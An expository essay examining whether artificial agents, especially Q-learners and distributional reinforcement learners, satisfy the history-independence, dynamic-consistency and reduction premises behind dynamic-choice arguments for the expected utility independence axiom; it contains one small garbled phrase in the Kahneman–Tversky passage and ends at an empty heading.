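# Which dynamic-choice assumptions artificial agents satisfy

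## What the dynamic-choice argument assumes about an agent

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under risk in economics and in much of philosophy. An agent that conforms to it assigns every possible outcome a number, called a utility, and prefers the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s by deriving it from a short list of axioms about preference. In later statements of that list, the independence axiom makes preferences linear in the probabilities, and it has attracted much of the criticism. Roughly, it requires that an agent who prefers one option to another still prefer it when both are combined with the same chance of some third outcome. Many people violate the axiom when researchers offer them pairs of gambles, and economists have developed rival theories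 that permit the violation.

Defenders of the independence axiom have answered with an argument about choices made over time. They say that an agent that violates the axiom will either make a plan and later abandon it or pay to stop itself from doing so, and that it does badly by its own standards in both cases. This argument assumes that the agent judges each decision without regard to what might have happened earlier but did not, and that it values a gamble in several stages the same as a one-stage gamble with the same outcomes and probabilities. Some versions also assume that the agent foresees its own later choices. An artificial agent (a program that selects actions) may do none of these things, sometimes by design.

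### Lotteries, trees, policies and returns

A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as 4,000 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. In a compound lottery, some outcomes are themselves lotteries. An example is a one-in-four chance of playing that first lottery. Multiplying the probabilities along each path turns it into a one-stage lottery with a 0.2 chance of 4,000.

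A decision tree represents a problem in which the agent's choices and chance events follow one another. The agent chooses at decision nodes, and chance events occur at chance nodes. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, give the example of a firm that decides whether to produce something, learns whether its unit cost is high or low, and then decides how to market the product. A plan for such a tree lists what to do at every decision node, including those the agent may never reach because of how chance events turn out. Sarin and Wakker call this a strategy and compare it to a set of instructions that someone else could carry out.

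Researchers who build artificial agents use the word "policy" for a rule that gives the agent's action, or action probabilities, for each situation it can distinguish. If two nodes look identical to the agent, its policy gives both the same action or probabilities, whatever led up to them. An agent whose inputs leave out part of the history therefore cannot carry out some of the plans that could be written for the tree. The return is the total reward an agent collects from a given moment to the end, sometimes discounted so that later reward counts for less. A policy and a tree together determine a lottery over returns, which is how claims about preferences between lotteries apply to these agents.

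### The two-stage example

X*p*Z denotes the lottery that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. Under the independence axiom, an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers X*p*Z to Y*p*Z, for every Z and every *p* above 0. An agent that maximizes expected utility satisfies this axiom because the expected utility of X*p*Z is *p*·U(X) + (1 − *p*)·U(Z), so the Z terms cancel in a comparison with Y*p*Z, leaving *p* times the difference between U(X) and U(Y).

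In their 1979 article *Prospect Theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to imagine choosing between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure, about a month's income for a family at the time, and a 0.8 chance of 4,000. Eighty per cent took the sure amount. The same people also considered a 0.25 chance of 3,000 and a 0.20 chance of 4,000, and 65 per cent chose theMore precisely, the chance of 4,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 0.75 chance of nothing mixed into both options. If the utility of nothing is 0, the majority answer to the first question implies that U(3,000) is greater than 0.8·U(4,000). The majority answer to the second implies that 0.25·U(3,000) is less than 0.20·U(4,000), and dividing by 0.25 shows that U(3,000) is less than 0.8·U(4,000), so no utility function fits both answers.

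Caution alone does not make an agent switch between the safer and riskier options. An agent that maximises the expected amount takes the riskier option in both pairs, since it expects 3,200 rather than 3,000 in the first and 800 rather than 750 in the second. A cautious agent whose utility is the square root of the amount takes the safer option in both pairs, since its expected utility is 54.8 rather than 50.6 in the first, and both figures are divided by four in the second. Switching violates expected utility theory, which both of these agents follow.

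*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) distinguishes several versions of the axiom, and the weaker ones are harder to violate. The weakest forbids only a reversal, in which the agent prefers X to Y and also prefers Y*p*Z to X*p*Z. The best-known counterexample to independence, published by Maurice Allais in 1953, does not by itself violate even the stronger version stated above. In it, the agent chooses between two mixtures that share a large chance of a million dollars, and between two that share the same chance of nothing, but the agent's preference between the unmixed parts is not specified. The choices about 3,000 and 4,000 are a reversal, so they violate every version of the axiom that Gustafsson considers for mixing in a common outcome.

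The second pair can also be spread over time. With probability 0.75 the game ends at 0; otherwise the agent chooses between 3,000 for sure and 4,000 with probability 0.8. At the start, planning to take the 3,000 gives a 0.25 chance of 3,000, and planning to take the gamble gives a 0.20 chance of 4,000. An agent with the common pattern prefers the gamble when it looks ahead from the start, but prefers the 3,000 when it considers the decision alone. The argument then depends on what the agent does when it reaches the decision.

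### From three premises to independence

The same decision can reach an agent in four ways:

1. The agent chooses between 3,000 for sure and 4,000 with probability 0.8, with nothing before it.
2. The agent plays the two-stage game, the first stage does not end it, and the agent now chooses.
3. The agent plays the two-stage game but must settle its choice before the first stage.
4. The agent chooses between a 0.25 chance of 3,000 and a 0.20 chance of 4,000, each settled by a single draw.

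Each premise of the argument links two adjacent cases on this list by requiring the agent to choose alike in both. History-independent evaluation means judging the options at a node only by what can still happen, which is the same in cases 1 and 2. Dynamic consistency means choosing at each node what one's best plan at the start prescribed, and it links cases 2 and 3. Reduction of compound lotteries means valuing a multi-stage lottery the same as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities, and it links cases 3 and 4. An agent that satisfies all three premises must therefore give the same answer in cases 1 and 4, as independence requires here.

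The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y. It receives Z with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise reaches a node where it chooses between X and Y. History-independent evaluation implies that it picks X at the node. Dynamic consistency then implies that, at the start, it preferred the plan to pick X to the plan to pick Y. Reduction implies that these plans are worth the same to the agent as the one-stage lotteries X*p*Z and Y*p*Z, so it prefers X*p*Z to Y*p*Z. The proof does not depend on the choice of Z or *p*.

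Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, gave the best-known argument of this sort. The title of Volij (1994), *Dynamic Consistency, Consequentialism and The Reduction of Compound Lotteries*, lists its three premises by their usual names. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, states that an agent with complete, transitive and continuous preferences that satisfies reduction and history-independence is dynamically consistent if and only if it satisfies independence. One can read this theorem as a proof that violating independence is irrational or, as Etchart-Vincent does, as a list of ways to violate independence and remain dynamically consistent, each of which requires giving up reduction or history-independence.

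Writers do not always state all three premises. Hammond defines consequentialist behaviour as behaviour that does not depend on the structure of the tree. This includes reduction, since splitting one draw into two changes only the structure. An online essay, *On The Independence Axiom*, presents Hammond's result with two premises and does not mention reduction. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes, so two routes to the same distribution are the same prospect by definition. Leaving reduction unstated may do little harm for human readers, but it hides the premise that an artificial agent breaks if it scores risk one stage at a time.

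People also seem to violate reduction. Kahneman and Tversky gave case 3 to another 141 respondents, who had to decide before the first stage, and 78 per cent chose the 3,000. That is close to the 80 per cent in case 1 and far from the 35 per cent who preferred the chance of 3,000 in case 4. The respondents apparently disregarded the first stage because both options shared it, so they valued the two-stage game differently from its one-stage equivalent. Nobody in the study faced case 2, so two failures that cancel each other out remain possible, but reduction is the obvious assumption to have failed. If so, most of the respondents would not have made a plan that they would later abandon.

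Gustafsson's 2020 article argues for independence without mentioning whether agents keep to their plans. Its central principle is that, at any node an agent can reach, the agent does not follow a plan if it prefers the prospect of another plan available there. In the two-stage game, an agent with the common pattern of preferences violates this principle whatever it does. It does so at the second stage if it takes the gamble, because it prefers 3,000 for sure, and at the start if it follows the plan that ends with the 3,000, because there it prefers the prospect of the other plan. The principle applies one fixed set of preferences over prospects at every node, including the first, so it combines history-independence with dynamic consistency. The argument therefore does not apply to an agent that lacks either one.

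### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose that an agent values a chance *p* of winning an amount *x*, and otherwise nothing, at *w*(*p*)·*x*, with *w*(1) = 1, *w*(0.8) = 0.7, *w*(0.25) = 0.28 and *w*(0.2) = 0.25. These weights are invented, but they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, as is common in rank-dependent utility, one of the theories that relax independence. The agent values 3,000 for sure at 3,000 and a 0.8 chance of 4,000 at 2,800, so it prefers the sure amount. In the one-stage form, it values a 0.25 chance of 3,000 at 840 and a 0.20 chance of 4,000 at 1,000, so it prefers the chance of 4,000. This is the common pattern of preferences, and what the agent does in the two-stage game depends on what kind of chooser it is.

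A naive chooser makes a plan without foreseeing that it will deviate from it. At the start it intends to take the gamble, because 1,000 is more than 840. At the second stage it takes the money instead, because 3,000 is more than 2,800. It satisfies history-independence and reduction but violates dynamic consistency.

A sophisticated chooser foresees its deviations and plans around them. It knows from the start that it will take the 3,000, so it rules out the other plan as one it would not carry out and chooses the best of those that remain. In this game it behaves exactly as the naive chooser does, because it has no move before the second stage. It never departs from the plan it adopts, but that plan is not its best plan, so it too gives up dynamic consistency in the sense used here. Etchart-Vincent gives the example of a person who can abstain from alcohol but cannot stop after the first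 glass, and who would most like to drink for a while and then stop. If naive, this person starts drinking and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated person never starts and so also misses the outcome that seemed best.

A resolute chooser carries out its original plan. At the second stage our agent would take the gamble although, had the tree begun there, it would have taken the 3,000. Dynamic consistency and reduction survive, and history-independence goes. (Philosophers dispute whether such a choice is rational; for the theorem it is enough that an agent could make it.)

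All three types keep reduction, but a fourth could give it up by folding back. In Sarin and Wakker's description, an agent folds back by working from the end of the tree to its beginning and replacing every chance node with the sure amount it finds equally good. With the weights above, such an agent replaces the gamble with 2,800 and then values a 0.25 chance of that at 784. It values the plan to take the 3,000 at 840, so it plans to take the 3,000, does take it, and has no regrets at any node. But it violates reduction, because it values the same 0.20 chance of 4,000 at 784 in two stages and at 1,000 in one. Sarin and Wakker also find that if an agent folds back with rank-dependent values and wants its values for whole plans to be rank-dependent as well, it can depart from expected utility in at most one stage.

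### What foresight adds

The derivation compares what an agent prefers at one node with what it prefers at another, so it doesn't require the agent to predict anything. Money-pump arguments try to show that an agent with the offending preferences would pay for something it could have kept for free, and there it matters whether the agent foresees the payment.

Suppose the agent with the weights above holds a ticket for the plan that ends with 3,000, which it values at 840. A trader offers to exchange this ticket for the gamble ticket for a fee of 100. The agent pays the fee whatever happens, so the fee lowers the new ticket's value by 100, to 900, and a naive agent accepts. If the second stage arrives, the trader offers to swap the gamble back for 3,000 for another 150, and the agent accepts again, since 2,850 is more than the 2,800 at which it values the gamble. It now has what its first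 ticket would have given it, minus 250 in fees. If the game ends at the first stage, it has lost 100. A sophisticated agent that knows about both offers refuses the first because it predicts that it would accept the second.

For that reason Gustafsson relies little on such pumps. The agent must know the whole set-up in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. An agent with that knowledge can reason by backward induction, predicting its choices at the last nodes and using those predictions to choose at earlier ones. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore contains a pump for agents that use foresight. Suppose our agent gets the gamble ticket for free, worth 1,000 to it if it could keep it, and is told that at the second stage it may exchange the gamble for 3,000 at no charge. At the start, it is offered the chance to cancel that later exchange for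 100. The agent predicts that without the cancellation it will make the exchange, which leaves it with the prospect it values at 840. With the cancellation it has the gamble less 100, which it values at 900, so it pays. If it had declined both offers, it would have had the gamble without a fee and been exactly 100 better off in every state of the world.

*On The Independence Axiom* claims that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps because they never form a plan they will abandon. The cancellation fee is a counterexample. Our agent pays the fee without abandoning any plan, because it correctly predicts that it would otherwise make the exchange. A naive agent keeps its 100 because it expects to decline the exchange, but then makes it. A resolute agent keeps its 100 and declines. The pump works only on an agent that correctly predicts its later choices and evaluates each node afresh.

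Backward induction's predictions are unreliable at nodes that an agent could reach only by an irrational move, because an agent there would have some reason to doubt its own future rationality. Gustafsson avoids this problem by designing the tree so that the agent has no further choices after the recommended move, which is to pay the fee. The argument therefore needs to assume only that the agent is rational, and trusts that it will be, at nodes it can reach without a mistake.

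A myopic agent has less foresight than a naive one. Gustafsson calls an agent myopic if it assesses each choice as though it were the only choice it would ever make, whereas a naive agent considers whole plans but not whether it will stick to them. Etchart-Vincent treats the two as one type. The difference may be hard to observe in people, but in a program it can be a matter of whether the system searches through future moves.

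### Closed branches and past gains

History-independence is often stated so broadly that it covers two different things. In the wording that Etchart-Vincent quotes, an agent need not know "where we've come from" or which branches used to be available. The latter are closed branches, the parts of the tree that the agent could have reached but no longer can. "Where we've come from" could also mean what the agent has already won or lost. The argument for independence requires an agent to ignore closed branches, but it doesn't require the agent to ignore past gains.

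Cases 1 and 2 offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and differ only in that the game in case 2 might have ended at 0. If the agent had also picked up 10,000 on the way to the second stage, the possible final totals would be 10,000, 13,000 and 14,000, and the matching version of case 1 would offer those totals too. The gain is part of every outcome that is still possible, so an agent that counts it is judging by what can still happen.

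The square-root agent shows the difference. If it has won nothing so far, it takes the 3,000. If it has already won 10,000, the sure option gives it a utility of √13,000, about 114.0, and the gamble gives 0.8·√14,000 + 0.2·√10,000, about 114.7, so it gambles. Its past gains change its choice, but it still maximises expected utility over total wealth and satisfies independence everywhere. Now suppose that it has won nothing and that the closed branch is different, so the game would have paid 50,000 had it ended at the first stage. The agent still takes the 3,000 at the second stage, because neither option includes the 50,000.

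The resolute version of the agent with the weights behaves differently. When the closed branch pays 0, its best plan is to gamble, and it does. If the closed branch pays 3,000 instead, the plan to take the money is worth exactly 3,000, because it always pays that amount. The plan to gamble pays at least 3,000 with probability 0.95 and pays 4,000 with probability 0.20. If *w*(0.95) is 0.86, the rank-dependent utility of that plan is 0.86 × 3,000 + 0.25 × 1,000, or 2,830, so the agent plans to take the 3,000, and does. It has the same holdings and options at the second stage in both versions, yet its choice depends on a prize it can no longer win.

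Machina (1989) defends this kind of dependence in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. He argues that a risk an agent has borne can still be relevant to what it should do next, even if the risk came to nothing. The standard illustration is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving the treat to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she prefers tossing a coin to either. After the coin falls for Abigail, the mother prefers to give Abigail the treat, although the only change since the toss is that the outcome in which Benjamin wins has been ruled out.

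Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat". Once the outcomes are fully described, the closed branch makes no further difference. The reply is convincing for this case, but it needs a limit. If one may always add more history to the outcomes, no sequence of choices can violate any axiom, because a finer description removes every apparent violation. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, but this makes a seemingly formal test depend on a substantive view of rational preference. The difficulty is smaller for many artificial agents, because their designers have written down a reward function, and the return supplies a description of outcomes that nobody chose in order to explain away a violation. That description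 is narrow, however, since an agent that scores actions by the return from now on ignores past gains as well as closed branches, which is more than the argument requires.

### Observations that would test each premise

An experimenter cannot observe a person's plan directly, or infer it from later choices when the question is whether those choices depart from it. Etchart-Vincent therefore has the agent commit itself in a matching problem, where it makes every decision before any chance event and the events keep their order. Sarin and Wakker also define the conditions as agreement between choices in matched trees. The definitions can therefore also be used as tests, and an experimenter can apply them more strictly to a program than to people, because a program can often be restored to an identical state and put through every version of the problem.

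To test whether an agent ignores closed branches, the tester compares cases 1 and 2, then varies the closed branch, its prize and its probability while keeping the running total and the remaining options fixed. The agent must have the same holdings in both cases, because otherwise a response to past gains will look like a response to closed branches. No experiment is needed if the agent's inputs carry no trace of the closed branch, since its policy then cannot respond to it. A difference between the agent's choices in cases 2 and 3 counts against dynamic consistency. In this comparison, the commitment must be free and binding, and the tester must supply it as part of the environment, because an agent that can bind itself in the original tree has an extra option and so faces a different problem. If the agent is a planning program whose plan can be inspected, the tester can compare the plan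 with the action directly. To test reduction, the tester compares cases 3 and 4, which give the same final probabilities in two draws and in one. An agent that learns from experience would have to learn both versions.

The cancellation fee tests foresight separately. The agent is told about the later exchange, and the test is whether it will pay to remove that exchange. Refusal alone proves little, because both naive and resolute agents refuse, so the answers have to be read together. The answers below are for agents with the weights above and for one that simply maximises the expected amount.

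| Agent | Choice alone (case 1) | Choice on arrival (case 2) | Binding choice at the start (case 3) | One-stage choice (case 4) | Pays 100 to cancel the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-amount maximiser | gamble | gamble | gamble | 4,000 at 0.20 | no |
| Naive | 3,000 | 3,000 | gamble | 4,000 at 0.20 | no |
| Sophisticated | 3,000 | 3,000 | gamble | 4,000 at 0.20 | yes |
| Resolute | 3,000 | gamble | gamble | 4,000 at 0.20 | no |
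| Folds back stage by stage | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 at 0.20 | no |

Second-stage choices alone do not distinguish the naive chooser from the one that folds back, though the two violate different premises. The resolute chooser looks like an expected-amount maximiser until it is offered the decision on its own. If a policy is random, the tester has to compare choice frequencies over enough runs to separate a real shift from noise.

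Agreement in one tree is also weak evidence of agreement in others. Sarin and Wakker impose their conditions only on the tree at hand, and allow that the same agent may violate them when the events come in a different order. A single clear disagreement shows that a premise does not hold generally, but showing that it does hold requires either many trees, with different prizes and probabilities on the closed branches, or a proof from the way the agent computes its choices.

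## Q-learning agents and the Bellman equation

Some agents compute their choices so simply that we can check the premises by examining the computation. The standard example is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989 as a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. A Q-learner keeps a table with one number, Q(*s*, *a*), for each state *s* and action *a*. The number estimates the average return from taking *a* in *s* and choosing the best actions after that. Unless it is exploring, the agent takes the action with the highest number in its current state.

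### The equation and the update

The theory of Q-learning assumes a Markov decision process, an environment in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next reward and the next state, whatever happened before. In such an environment the correct numbers satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*] + γ · Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

The first term is the expected immediate reward. The second is the average value of the best action *a*′ in each possible next state *s*′, weighted by the probability of that state. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and is 1 until stated otherwise.

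Someone who knows the probabilities can solve the Bellman equation by working backward from the end of the decision tree. At the second stage of the two-stage example, the sure option is worth 3,000 and the gamble is worth 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200, so the agent gambles and the node is worth 3,200. The start is then worth 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 3,200 = 800. Planning to take the sure 3,000 would make the start worth only 0.25 × 3,000 = 750, so the agent's choice at the second stage matches its best plan at the start.

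A Q-learner does not know the probabilities and learns from experience instead. After each step it changes one entry of its table:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α · [*r* + γ · max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

The bracket is the reward the agent has just received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. The learning rate α is the fraction of that difference added to the estimate in the table. If the estimate for the gamble is 3,000 and α is 0.1, a win raises it to 3,100 and a loss lowers it to 2,700. At 3,200, a win adds 80 and a loss subtracts 320, and since wins are four times as common, the changes balance on average. The table converges to the solution of the Bellman equation if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite.

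### How the equation produces the three premises

Reduction holds because the Bellman equation averages over next states. The gamble contributes 0.25 × (0.8 × 4,000) to the value of the starting state, which equals 0.20 × 4,000, so two draws get the same value as one draw with the same final probabilities. With discounting, an extra stage that takes an extra time step lowers the value, but this doesn't violate reduction because the discounted returns are different outcomes.

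The agent is history-independent because its table has only one entry for the gamble at the second stage. If the closed branch pays 50,000 instead of 0, the value of the start rises from 800 to 38,300, but the two entries at the second-stage node remain 3,000 and 3,200. The agent is also dynamically consistent, because the same maximum is used to calculate the value of the start and to pick the action on arrival. The update assumes that the agent will later take its highest-valued action, which matters more for agents that plan. The agent must therefore also satisfy independence, and it does because it maximises an average.

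All of this concerns the mean return. A designer who wants a cautious agent might try to keep the same recursion but replace the mean in the table with another quantity, such as the median return or a rank-dependent value.

### Statistics that can be passed backwards

Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call a set of statistics Bellman closed if the same formula can be used in every environment to calculate them for any state and action from the immediate reward, the discount factor and the same statistics at the next states. The mean is Bellman closed by itself. The variance is closed only together with the mean, and the first *K* moments (the averages of the return, its square, its cube and so on) are closed as a set.

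The median return of a state cannot be computed from the medians of the next states alone. Suppose one next state yields 10 for sure, and another yields 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Both have a median of 10. If the agent reaches one of them with probability 0.6 and otherwise receives 15, the overall median is 10 with the first state and 15 with the second. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that storing further statistics alongside the median or other quantiles does not fix this.

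Bellman closedness concerns evaluating a given policy. An agent that uses the recursion to choose actions needs a further condition, because each choice it makes late in the tree must also be right from the standpoint of every earlier point.

### The theorem of Marthe, Garivier and Vernade

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which objectives a backward recursion can optimise exactly. They consider problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and give the recursion the best possible conditions by letting it carry the whole probability distribution of the return instead of a summary. An objective is then a functional *s*, a rule that assigns a number to each distribution. Starting at the last step, the recursion calculates the distribution of the return for each action in each state, keeps the action whose distribution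 scores highest on *s*, and passes that distribution back one step. The functional is *Bellman optimizable* if, in every Markov decision process, the resulting distributions score at least as high on *s* as those of any other policy, for every state, action and step.

Their Lemma 2 gives two properties that every such functional has. For distributions X, Y and Z, and with X*p*Z again the mixture that gives X with probability *p*:

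- **Independence.** If *s*(X) ≥ *s*(Y), then *s*(X*p*Z) ≥ *s*(Y*p*Z) for every Z and every *p*.
- **Translation.** If *s*(X) ≥ *s*(Y), then *s*(X + *c*) ≥ *s*(Y + *c*) for every amount *c*, where X + *c* is X with *c* added to each outcome.

(The lemma as printed has some strict inequalities. The proof in the appendix works with the weak ones given here, which are also what the theorem needs.)

Each proof uses a small tree in which the recursion fails. In the tree for independence, the agent receives Z with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise chooses between X and Y. If *s* ranks X at least as high as Y but ranks X*p*Z below Y*p*Z, the recursion may keep X at the node and end up with the worse mixture at the start. This happens to the rank-dependent agent from the previous section. At the second stage the recursion keeps the 3,000, so it values the start at 840, although a policy worth 1,000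 was available.

In the test for translation, the first step pays *c* for certain and the agent then chooses between X and Y. The square-root agent from the previous section fails this test. When *c* = 10,000, the recursion selects the sure 3,000, which is better when the choice is evaluated alone, but the gamble is better once the 10,000 is included.

Theorem 2 states that, among continuous functionals, only the exponential utilities are Bellman optimizable:

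U(R) = (1/λ) · log E[exp(λR)]

The mean return is the special case λ = 0, and any increasing transformation of U ranks policies in the same way. "Continuous" here means that *s* changes little when one moves a little probability, or moves probability a short distance. (The measure of distance is the Wasserstein-1 metric.)

The proof has two steps. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a continuous functional with the independence property ranks distributions by the expected value of some function *f* of the return. The second step uses translation to find *f*. Take an even chance of 0 or *h*, and let φ(*h*) be the sure amount that is exactly as good. Translation requires the two to stay equally good when the agent receives any extra amount *x*:

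½ · [*f*(*x*) + *f*(*x* + *h*)] = *f*(*x* + φ(*h*))

Differentiating twice with respect to *h* and then setting *h* to 0 gives *f*″(*x*) = β · *f*′(*x*), where β = 4φ″(0) is a constant. If β is 0, *f* is a straight line and the agent maximises the mean. Otherwise *f* is an exponential. These are the utility functions with constant absolute risk aversion, for which a person's wealth doesn't affect which gambles they accept.

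A Q-learner can therefore be cautious. The update rule that Marthe and colleagues give for exponential utilities goes back to work by Vivek Borkar. With λ = −0.001, the agent values the second-stage gamble at about 1,539, so it takes the 3,000. At the start, it values the plan to take the 3,000 at 271 and the plan to gamble at 219, so its plan and action agree again, this time on the safe option.

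| Objective | Independence | Translation | Backward recursion always finds the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential utility | yes | yes | yes, without discounting |
| Expected square root of the total | yes | no | no |
| Rank-dependent value with the weights used earlier | no | yes | no |
| Median | no | yes | no |

Independence means that the choice at a node does not depend on branches that can no longer be reached, and translation means that it does not depend on past rewards. These are the two kinds of history that the previous section separated. The dynamic-choice argument requires only independence. The square-root agent has this property, and would satisfy every premise if it could see its running total. A table indexed by state alone imposes both properties, because it records neither past rewards nor prizes that are out of reach.

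The theorem depends on continuity. Backward induction works without error for an agent that maximises its worst possible return, because the worst case at a node is the worst of what follows. *Bellman Unbiasedness* includes the minimum and maximum among the statistics that can be Bellman closed. Such an agent prefers 3,000 for sure to the gamble, but is indifferent once both are mixed with a chance of getting 0. It satisfies the weak independence property of Lemma 2 but violates the stricter axiom, which requires the preference to survive mixing. It never reverses a preference, so it is not an example of the common pattern.

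The theorem also limits distributional reinforcement learning, in which agents learn the distribution of the return and not only its mean. This approach has improved performance in practice, but it does not expand the set of objectives that an agent can optimise exactly. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, reach the same conclusion for agents whose state leaves out past reward. They expand the set by adding a running total of past reward to the state.

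### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ below 1, the return from an earlier step is the reward plus γ times the later return. The agent's ranking of later options must now stay the same when the amounts are multiplied by γ, as well as when a constant is added to them. Exponential utilities don't meet this requirement, because they make an agent risk-averse about large sums and nearly risk-neutral about small ones. The agent with λ = −0.001 prefers a sure 3,000 to the gamble on 4,000. Discounting at 0.9 per step for 22 steps reduces these amounts to about a tenth, and the agent prefers the gamble on 400, which is worth 306 to it, to a sure 300. So 22 steps before the choice, it would plan to gamble, but when the time came it would take the sure 3,000.

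The mean is the only continuous functional left. Rowland and colleagues have a similar result for evaluation. With discounting, a finite set of statistics that are each an average of some function of the return is Bellman-closed exactly when it is equivalent to the first few moments, and the mean is the only moment that is closed on its own. A designer can still maximise an exponential utility of the discounted return by changing the exponent at each step, a method that Marthe and colleagues credit to Chung and Sobel. The agent's policy then depends on the time as well as the state.

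### States that leave out something relevant

The results so far assume that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. In most applications, the agent sees only part of its environment and works from a summary of what it has observed and done. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, call this summary the agent state and give two conditions under which the Bellman equation over agent states yields a policy that no use of the full history could improve. The agent state and the action must predict both the expected reward and the next agent state as well as the full history would. The summary can safely omit closed branches and past rewards unless they help with these predictions. A window of the last few observations, which many game-playing agents use, does not meet the conditions in general.

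Suppose the second stage of the two-stage game has two versions that the agent cannot tell apart. The gamble wins with probability 0.8 in one version, where it is worth 3,200, and with probability 0.5 in the other, where it is worth 2,000. The agent's table has a single entry for the gamble, covering both versions. If the agent meets the two versions equally often in training, the entry settles at 2,600 and the agent takes the 3,000. If it meets the better version 90% of the time, the entry settles at 3,080 and the agent gambles. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, prove more generally that Q-learning on an incomplete state still converges under standard conditions, but to values that depend on how the agent behaved while it was learning.

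Their example shows how much such an agent can lose. The agent moves along a row of cells, many of which look alike. In each cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the next cell, while the other gives a reward of -1 and sends it back to the first. An agent that remembered its own actions could work out where it was and earn 1 at every step, for a total of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that follows a fixed rule based only on what it sees can earn at most 4.022. If the rule can also vary over a repeating cycle of three steps, the maximum rises to 7.479, and with a cycle of nine steps it rises to 9.607. The best plan requires different actions in cells that look the same, so an agent with a fixed rule departs from it. This is a failure of dynamic consistency in the sense used here, although the agent's preferences never change.

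Q-learning can find the optimal values even when rewards and transitions depend on the full history and the agent's state omits some of it. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments where this happens because histories that share a state also share the same optimal values.

### Shared parameters

Large problems have too many states for a table, so designers replace it with a function, often a neural network, whose parameters serve all states at once. An update for one state then changes the values of others, so the prize on a closed branch can affect the choice at a node. In an extreme case, the function gives the same value to collecting the closed branch's prize and to playing the gamble, and training weights the two equally. If the closed branch pays 0, the shared value is 1,600 and the agent takes the 3,000. If it pays 50,000, the shared value is 26,600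 and the agent gambles. The agent cannot reach the closed branch when it chooses, but that branch's prize affected its parameters during training. A tester would find this effect by training a fresh agent on each tree, but not by testing a single trained agent on different trees.

Even in the simplest case, where the value is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, the Bellman equation may have no exact solution of this form. Theorists then look for a solution to a projected equation, which replaces the right-hand side with the nearest function of this form. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (2025) examines agents that explore by acting at random with probability ε. In one example, the projected equation has no solution, one solution or several, depending on ε. In another, raising ε creates a solution with the optimal policy,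 but Q-learning cannot converge to it and ends with a worse policy. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) shows ten training runs from the same starting point. Nine converge to one solution, and the tenth approaches another.

Some failures are less serious than they look because a lower learning rate fixes them. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives an example with one state, one action and no reward, in which a learning rate of 0.5 makes each update multiply the parameter by −4. The estimate grows without limit although the correct value is 0, but any rate below 0.2 would prevent this. It is more serious when the same equation has several solutions, because two copies of one algorithm, trained on the same game, may then choose differently for reasons unrelated to the objective their designer set. And where the approximation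 leaves the Bellman equation unsatisfied, the value that the agent assigns to the start no longer matches what it will do later, so a binding choice made at the start can differ from the choice it makes on arrival.

### Unfinished training

A Q-learner can look cautious during training even though it is built to maximise the mean payoff. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) study a simpler learner that repeatedly faces the same choice, tracks the average payoff of each option, and usually takes the option with the higher average. They prove that if a sure option and a symmetric risky one have the same mean, and exploration declines slowly enough, the probability that the learner takes the sure option approaches 1. After bad luck with the risky option, the learner avoids it and so collects few results that would correct its low estimate, whereas after good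 luck it tries the option more often and the estimate comes back down. The bias can persist for a time even when the risky option has the higher mean.

The choice between 3,000 and the gamble is such a case. If the learner loses the first time it gambles, its average payoff from the gamble is 0, and it needs at least four wins to raise that average above 3,000. If it explores at random in one round out of ten, it tries the gamble in about 5 per cent of rounds, so four attempts take 80 rounds on average, and some may lose. Two corrections restore risk neutrality in the model: giving more weight to payoffs from options the learner was unlikely to choose, and adding a bonus to its estimates of options it has seldom tried. The proofs do not cover Q-learning with many states, but the mechanism requires only that the learner use its own estimates to decide which options to try.

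A constant learning rate can also bias the agent against risk. At α = 0.1, a single payoff of zero lowers a correct estimate of 3,200 to 2,880, and the agent switches to the sure amount until exploration raises the estimate again. This bias should be weaker in the choice between a 0.25 chance of 3,000 and a 0.20 chance of 4,000, because both options are risky. An undertrained learner might therefore show the same pattern as Kahneman and Tversky's respondents without having preferences that violate independence.

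### Form and preference

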